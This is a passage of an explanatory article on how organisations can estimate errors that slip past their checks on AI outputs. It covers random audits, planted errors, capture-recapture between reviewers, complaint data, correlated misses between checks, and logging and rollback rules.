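In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act makes some of these choices legal requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many AI medical devices and systems used in hiring, but normally not a shop's refund assistant. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For some uses of biometric identification, at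 least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, set a starting date of August 2, 2026 for most of these systems, and August 2, 2027 for those built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so a provider should check which dates are in force. Article 14 does not set a minimum detection rate.

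## Estimating how many errors got through

An error that passes every check looks the same in a company's records as a correct output, so nobody can count undetected errors directly. A company can estimate their number by auditing a random sample, planting known errors, comparing what two reviewers find, or working back from complaints and other signs that appear later.

### Auditing a random sample

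In a random audit, experts establish the ground truth for a random sample of the outputs that passed every check. Investigating flagged outputs cannot replace this audit. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that labeling the items a filter selects (here, the flagged outputs) puts no useful limit on how much the filter missed, however many items are labeled.

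Suppose a company's checks accept 10,000 refund decisions in a month, and experts examine 300 of them and find no errors. There may still be some. If 1% of the decisions were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.99^300 = 4.9%). The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% are wrong, which still allows for up to 100 wrong decisions. The shortcut for this calculation is called the rule of three. If a random sample of n outputs contains no errors:

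95% upper bound ≈ 3 / n

*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates that getting an upper bound below 0.1% on the error rate requires checking 2,995 outputs and finding no errors. At ten minutes per output, that is about 500 hours of expert work. If reviewers found one error, they would need to check about 4,740 outputs in total to get the same bound.

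| Errors found in 300 outputs | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 8 | 2.7% | 4.8% |

Checking outputs can't practically establish that a failure is very rare. A hospital would need about three million outputs without a fatal error to show that a model makes fewer than one per million. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that someone who starts out thinking failure rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000 are equally likely should be only 56% sure of the lower rate after 520 tests without a failure.

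A low bound also doesn't show that the checks work well. If 1% of outputs were wrong to begin with, an audit showing that at most 0.5% are wrong and undetected proves only that the checks catch at least half of the errors.

#### How audits go wrong

The experts can miss errors too. If they recognize only 70% of the errors they examine, finding no errors in a sample of 300 gives an upper bound of about 1.4% on the error rate instead of 1%. They can also mark correct outputs as wrong, which inflates the estimate. If 1% of outputs are wrong, and the experts recognize 80% of those but also mark 1% of correct outputs as wrong, the estimated error rate will be about 1.8%. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) cites a study in which experts found labeling errors in 52.8% of one set of test questions about databases and 62.8% of another. Correcting the labels changed which AI agents ranked highest.

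An audit can also repeat the original mistake if the auditor relies on the same file. An auditor who sees only "change of mind" in the file on the broken headphones will approve the wrong refund. Reading the customer's message or phoning the customer would reveal the error.

The US unemployment insurance system audits decisions this thoroughly, though state agencies make them, not AI. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*, each state examines at least 360 or 480 randomly chosen payments a year, depending on its workload, and 150 of each of three types of denial. Investigators collect the facts again from claimants, employers and others. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) reports that over ten years, between 9% and 19% of denials were improper, errors that an audit of payments alone would have missed.

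The company should decide the size of the audit in advance. If experts keep going after a bad result but stop after a good one, the usual formulas make the system look safer than it is. The company can sample some outputs more heavily than others, as long as it knows each output's chance of being picked. If it audits 1 in 10 refunds above $500 and 1 in 100 of the rest, each error found among the large refunds counts as 10 in the estimate, and each error found among the rest counts as 100.

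A model judge can examine far more outputs than experts can, but the company then has to correct for the judge's mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring these on a sample that people have also labeled. With d as the judge's detection rate and f as its false alarm rate, the standard correction is:

Error rate = (share of outputs flagged − f) / (d − f)

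If a judge with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% flags 12% of accepted outputs, the estimated share of those outputs that contain errors is (0.12 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 2.9%. If the false alarm rate is really 11%, the estimate falls to 1.4%. When errors are rare, a small mistake in the false alarm rate can halve or double the estimate. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can also differ from one agent to the next, so the company has to measure them again when it changes its agent. According to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), mistakes in the human labels also distort the correction for the judge's errors.

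### Planting known errors

If a company plants errors among the outputs that reviewers see, it can measure how many they catch and assume that they catch the same share of real ones:

Real errors ≈ real errors caught / detection rate on planted errors

Suppose reviewers catch 44% of planted errors, as the teachers scoring videos did, and also catch 11 real errors. The estimated total is 11 / 0.44, or 25 real errors, of which the reviewers missed 14.

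The detection rate and the number of real catches are both uncertain. If the 44% comes from 22 catches out of 50, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 59%, which would put the number of missed errors between 8 and 26. Chance in the 11 real catches widens that range further. Someone also has to confirm that the 11 are actually errors, because false alarms would inflate the estimate. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes both measuring the detection rate and confirming the catches for an AI program that checks research papers. Researchers planted 90 mistakes in 15 papers to see how many the program caught, and people verified the problems it flagged in 60 published papers.

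The method assumes that planted errors are as hard to see as real ones. If reviewers catch 44% of planted errors but only 20% of real ones, 11 real errors caught means that 55 existed and 44 got through, about three times the 14 that the method would estimate. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues write that Harlan Mills proposed planting defects in software in 1972, and that John Musa and colleagues later argued that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones.

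Work on AI supports the objection. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested a detector that compares the meaning of an answer with its source. The detector perfectly separated correct answers from hallucinations made by swapping answers between questions. When ChatGPT wrote the hallucinations, the detector wrongly flagged every correct answer. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) similarly cautions against comparing detection scores across tests whose errors were obtained in different ways.

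The difficulty of planted errors depends on who writes them. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review the papers. Litvak replaced the first set of errors because it was too easy. Many of the harder errors involved deleting information, such as how the researchers calculated their main measure. The best system caught 71 of the final 100, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the paper reported every measure and every excluded participant. A company that plants only wrong statements would not learn how well its reviewers notice missing information.

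Estimating each type of error separately can help. If 45% of the planted errors are wrong amounts and 55% are misread messages, the overall detection rate is still about 44%.

| Type of error | Real errors caught | Detection rate on planted errors | Estimated real errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong amount | 8 | 80% | 10 |
| Misread message | 3 | 15% | 20 |
| **Total** | **11** | **about 44%** | **30** |

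The estimate rises from 25 to 30 because misread messages make up a larger share of the real errors than of the errors reviewers caught. Litvak proposes scaling up the counts this way but points out that it fails for types of error that nobody catches, since their count is zero.

Planted errors should also be sparse, because reviewers may catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test that, for a similar reason, spreads 12 errors across three copies of each paper. Some of the errors are subtle, some are clear and some are blatant.

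### Comparing two reviewers

A company can also estimate undetected errors without planting any, by having two people review the same outputs separately. Suppose reviewer A finds 20 errors, reviewer B finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. B found half of A's errors, which suggests that B finds about half of all errors. If 15 is half, there are 30 in total:

Total errors ≈ (A's finds × B's finds) / finds in common = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

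Together they found 25 different errors, so about 5 got past both. This method is called capture-recapture because ecologists use it to estimate animal populations, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a later catch. Software engineers have used it since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection (*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, 2004).

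A common adjustment for small numbers adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. Here it gives 21 × 16 / 11 − 1, or 29.5. It also gives an estimate when the reviewers found no errors in common, though that estimate is very unreliable.

The formula assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every error is equally easy to find. The estimate is too low when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose both use last year's refund policy, so they miss another 20 decisions that are wrong only under the new one. They still find 20 and 15 errors, with 10 in common, so the estimate is still 30. In fact there are 50 errors, and 25 got through instead of 5.

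Briand and colleagues tested the method on inspections by NASA professionals of software requirements documents with known defects. The estimates were usually too low. No version of the method was accurate enough to rely on with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the versions they recommended were typically off by 5% to 16% of the true number. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults, because software inspections do not fully meet its assumptions (*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*).

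False alarms have the opposite effect. If 5 of B's 15 finds are not real errors, the correct calculation is 20 × 10 / 10, or 20 errors, and the original estimate of 30 is 50% too high. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) measured this effect against a known true count in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*. They used a text search to estimate how often the parts of a large computer-checked proof refer to one another. About 82% of the search's matches were correct, and the estimate was 1.22 times the true number.

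An expert should therefore confirm every reported error before anyone applies the formula. Even then, a company with two reviewers should treat the result as a rough minimum. Two reviewers who find almost the same errors may have found nearly all of them, or they may have missed the same ones because they had the same training.

### Using later signals

Complaints, reversed decisions, repeat hospital visits and security breaches can reveal errors that every check missed. These events can result from any output, not just those sampled for review, and they may settle cases that nobody could have judged at the time, such as a faint shadow on a scan. But only some errors lead to such an event, and the share that does depends on whom the error harms.

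Suppose a company wrongly refuses refunds to 100 customers and overpays another 100. If 40% of the refused customers complain and 2% of the overpaid ones report it, the company hears about 42 errors, 40 of which are refusals. It might conclude that its model is too strict and loosen the rules, which would lead to more overpayments, most of which would go unreported.

To turn complaints into an estimate, the company needs to know what share of affected customers complain, which it can estimate from a random audit. If an audit finds 20 wrongful refusals and 8 of those customers had already complained, the reporting rate is 40%, so 40 confirmed complaints suggest about 100 wrongful refusals. With only 20 cases in the audit, the plausible range is roughly 60 to 210. The company also has to allow enough time for customers to complain and exclude complaints prompted by the audit.

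Drug regulators face the same problem with side effects. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that official guidance advises against estimating how common a side effect is from reports that doctors and patients choose to send in. For a side effect that no trial participant had, the guidance recommends the rule of three instead.

The US unemployment audits count improper denials that an appeal or the state agency had already corrected separately from those still uncorrected. The uncorrected denials are the closest equivalent to undetected errors, and counting only successful appeals would leave them out.

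A hospital that watches for repeat visits has to allow for patients who would have returned anyway. If 500 of every 10,000 patients normally come back within a month, 30 missed diagnoses could raise that to 530, but so, easily, could chance alone. In security, a year without a known breach is weak evidence of safe code, because attackers may not have looked yet or may have got in unnoticed.

### Combining checks

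Most systems use more than one check, and multiplying the checks' miss rates can badly underestimate how many errors remain. Suppose 300 of 10,000 refund decisions are wrong. A rule check catches 60% of the errors, leaving 120 for a reviewer who normally catches 40%. Multiplying the miss rates gives an estimate of 72 remaining errors, but as many as 120 could remain if the reviewer misses the same errors as the rule check.

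| | Misses are independent | Remaining errors are harder |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong decisions | 300 | 300 |
| Left after the rule check | 120 | 120 |
| Reviewer's detection rate on those | 40% | 15% |
| Caught by the reviewer | 48 | 18 |
| **Undetected errors** | **72** | **102** |
| Residual error rate | 0.72% | 1.02% |

The reviewer's overall ability can be the same in both columns. A reviewer who catches 15% of the 120 hard errors and 57% of the 180 that the rule check catches would find 120 of the 300 working alone, or 40%. The company would measure 40% in a test on ordinary errors and then expect 72 undetected errors when there are actually 102.

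The company can put limits on the estimate even without knowing how much the two checks' misses overlap. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses the fact that two checks cannot both miss more errors than the better one misses alone. Here the upper limit is 120, which would mean that the reviewer catches none of the errors the rule check misses. The number can fall below 72 only if the reviewer catches a larger share of those errors than of errors in general.

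The remaining errors are probably harder to catch than those already found. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Suggested answers made people much more accurate on the 46 questions the model got right, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy on the 76 it got wrong. Model judges also tend to make the same mistakes as each other, so adding another may help less than one would expect from its detection rate alone.

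The most direct way to test whether the misses are independent is to plant errors that are known to pass the rule check. If the company plants 100 misread messages, the reviewer will catch about 40 if the misses are independent and about 15 if they are not, a difference that is easy to detect. A random audit would need roughly 6,000 outputs to distinguish a residual error rate of 0.72% from one of 1.02%. A smaller audit is still worth running because it can reveal types of error that nobody thought to plant.

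#### When clinicians and models miss the same cases

The same question arises when a hospital uses a model as a second opinion. In October 2026, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, proposed that hospitals measure how often a clinician and a model are wrong on the same cases before they adopt the model. The audit has four steps:

1. Clinicians record their diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer.
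2. The hospital runs a fixed version of the model on the same information.
3. Evaluators score both against a reference standard chosen in advance.
4. They count the cases in which both were right, only one was wrong, or both were wrong.

The paper gives an invented example with 1,000 cases.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Clinician right** | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| **Clinician wrong** | 80 | 15 | 95 |
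| **Total** | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in 9.5% × 7.5% of cases, or about 7 in 1,000. In the example, both are wrong in 15 in 1,000, which is 2.1 times as many. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might refuse a model if the ratio of actual to expected shared errors is above 1.2, and set a stricter limit where an error could do serious harm.

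That ratio is a demanding standard and a poor guide to how useful the model is. In the example, the model is right in 80 of the 95 cases the clinician gets wrong, so comparing their answers could still expose 84% of the clinician's errors. If their errors were independent, the comparison would expose 92.5%. A hospital might reasonably accept that difference if it has time to investigate the disagreements, which include the 60 cases where only the model is wrong. The 15 shared errors matter most when both give the same wrong answer, because then there is no disagreement to investigate.

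The ratio is also hard to measure. At the error rates in the example, a clinician and a model with fully independent errors would pass the test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could establish the right diagnosis for 20,000 cases. When the result is too uncertain, the paper recommends examining more cases or using the model only for the kinds of case where the overlap is low.

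Even very different reviewers will probably miss some of the same errors, because some cases are hard for everyone. In a 1986 experiment, 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A study of 2,133 written medical cases found that models' errors resembled each other more than they resembled physicians' errors, which is encouraging for hospitals that pair physicians with models.

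Letting the clinician and the model see each other's answers can destroy that advantage. In a sample of 58 cases from a randomized trial, the model reproduced every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it answered second, and 3% of the time when it answered first. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) similarly argues that, for code, whether a person's errors are independent of a model's should be measured, and that a badly organized review can easily undo that independence. Amoei and colleagues therefore want clinicians to record their own judgment first in every case, and a second clinician who has seen neither answer to settle disagreements.

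Their paper has no measurements from a real hospital, and they know of no published audit of this kind. For now, the paper is useful for its method, which would work equally well for a refund reviewer and a rule check.

### What to log

All of these estimates require records of the outputs that passed. A company using AI can start by recording fewer items than the US unemployment audits, which record about 110 for each case, including the cause of an error, who was responsible, where in the process someone detected it, and what the agency and employer had done beforehand.

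| What to log | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, prompt, rules and documents | Linking a rise in errors to a change |
| The result of every check, including passes | Measuring what each check adds to the others |
| The reviewer's own answer, before seeing the model's | Counting shared errors |
| Each output's chance of selection for the audit | Weighting the errors that the audit finds |
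| A hidden mark on planted errors | Removing them before anyone acts on them |
| The confirmed cause of each error | Finding other outputs with the same fault |
| Later complaints, reversals and repeat visits | Estimating what share of errors people report |

### When to stop or roll back

Before launch, a company should decide who has the authority to pause the system and how many undetected errors it will accept, based on what each one costs. Otherwise, people who want to keep the system running can always argue that the latest bad result was a fluke.

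Suppose the limit is 1% of accepted outputs, and experts audit 300 outputs every week. If the error rate is exactly 1%, they would find an average of three errors a week, so finding three is no reason to stop. They would find eight or more in only about 1% of weeks. But over a year of weekly audits, there is about a 45% chance that this would happen at least once. Raising the threshold for stopping from eight to ten cuts this chance to about 5%, but delays the response to a real problem. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends a confidence sequence, a range for the error rate that remains valid however often the company checks it.

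A system can exceed its error limit without triggering an alarm. A week with no errors in 300 outputs is only just enough to support a limit of 1%, and a single error would make it insufficient. Before launch, and after any major change, the upper bound on the error rate should be below the limit. Until it is, the company can have people handle every case or restrict the system to cases where an error would do little harm.

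Some errors justify blocking an action after a single case. If an agent pays a refund to a stranger's account and engineers can reproduce the error, the company knows the fault is real without estimating how often it occurs. It should immediately block that kind of action until a test shows that the fix works.

Rolling back to an earlier version helps only if the new version caused the problem. If the refund policy changed and the model did not, the old version will make the same mistakes. The company also has to deal with the outputs that people have already acted on. If an audit finds that the agent recorded the reason for returning a broken product as a change of mind, the company can search its log for other refunds with that reason, read the customers' messages, and pay the difference to those who received too little.
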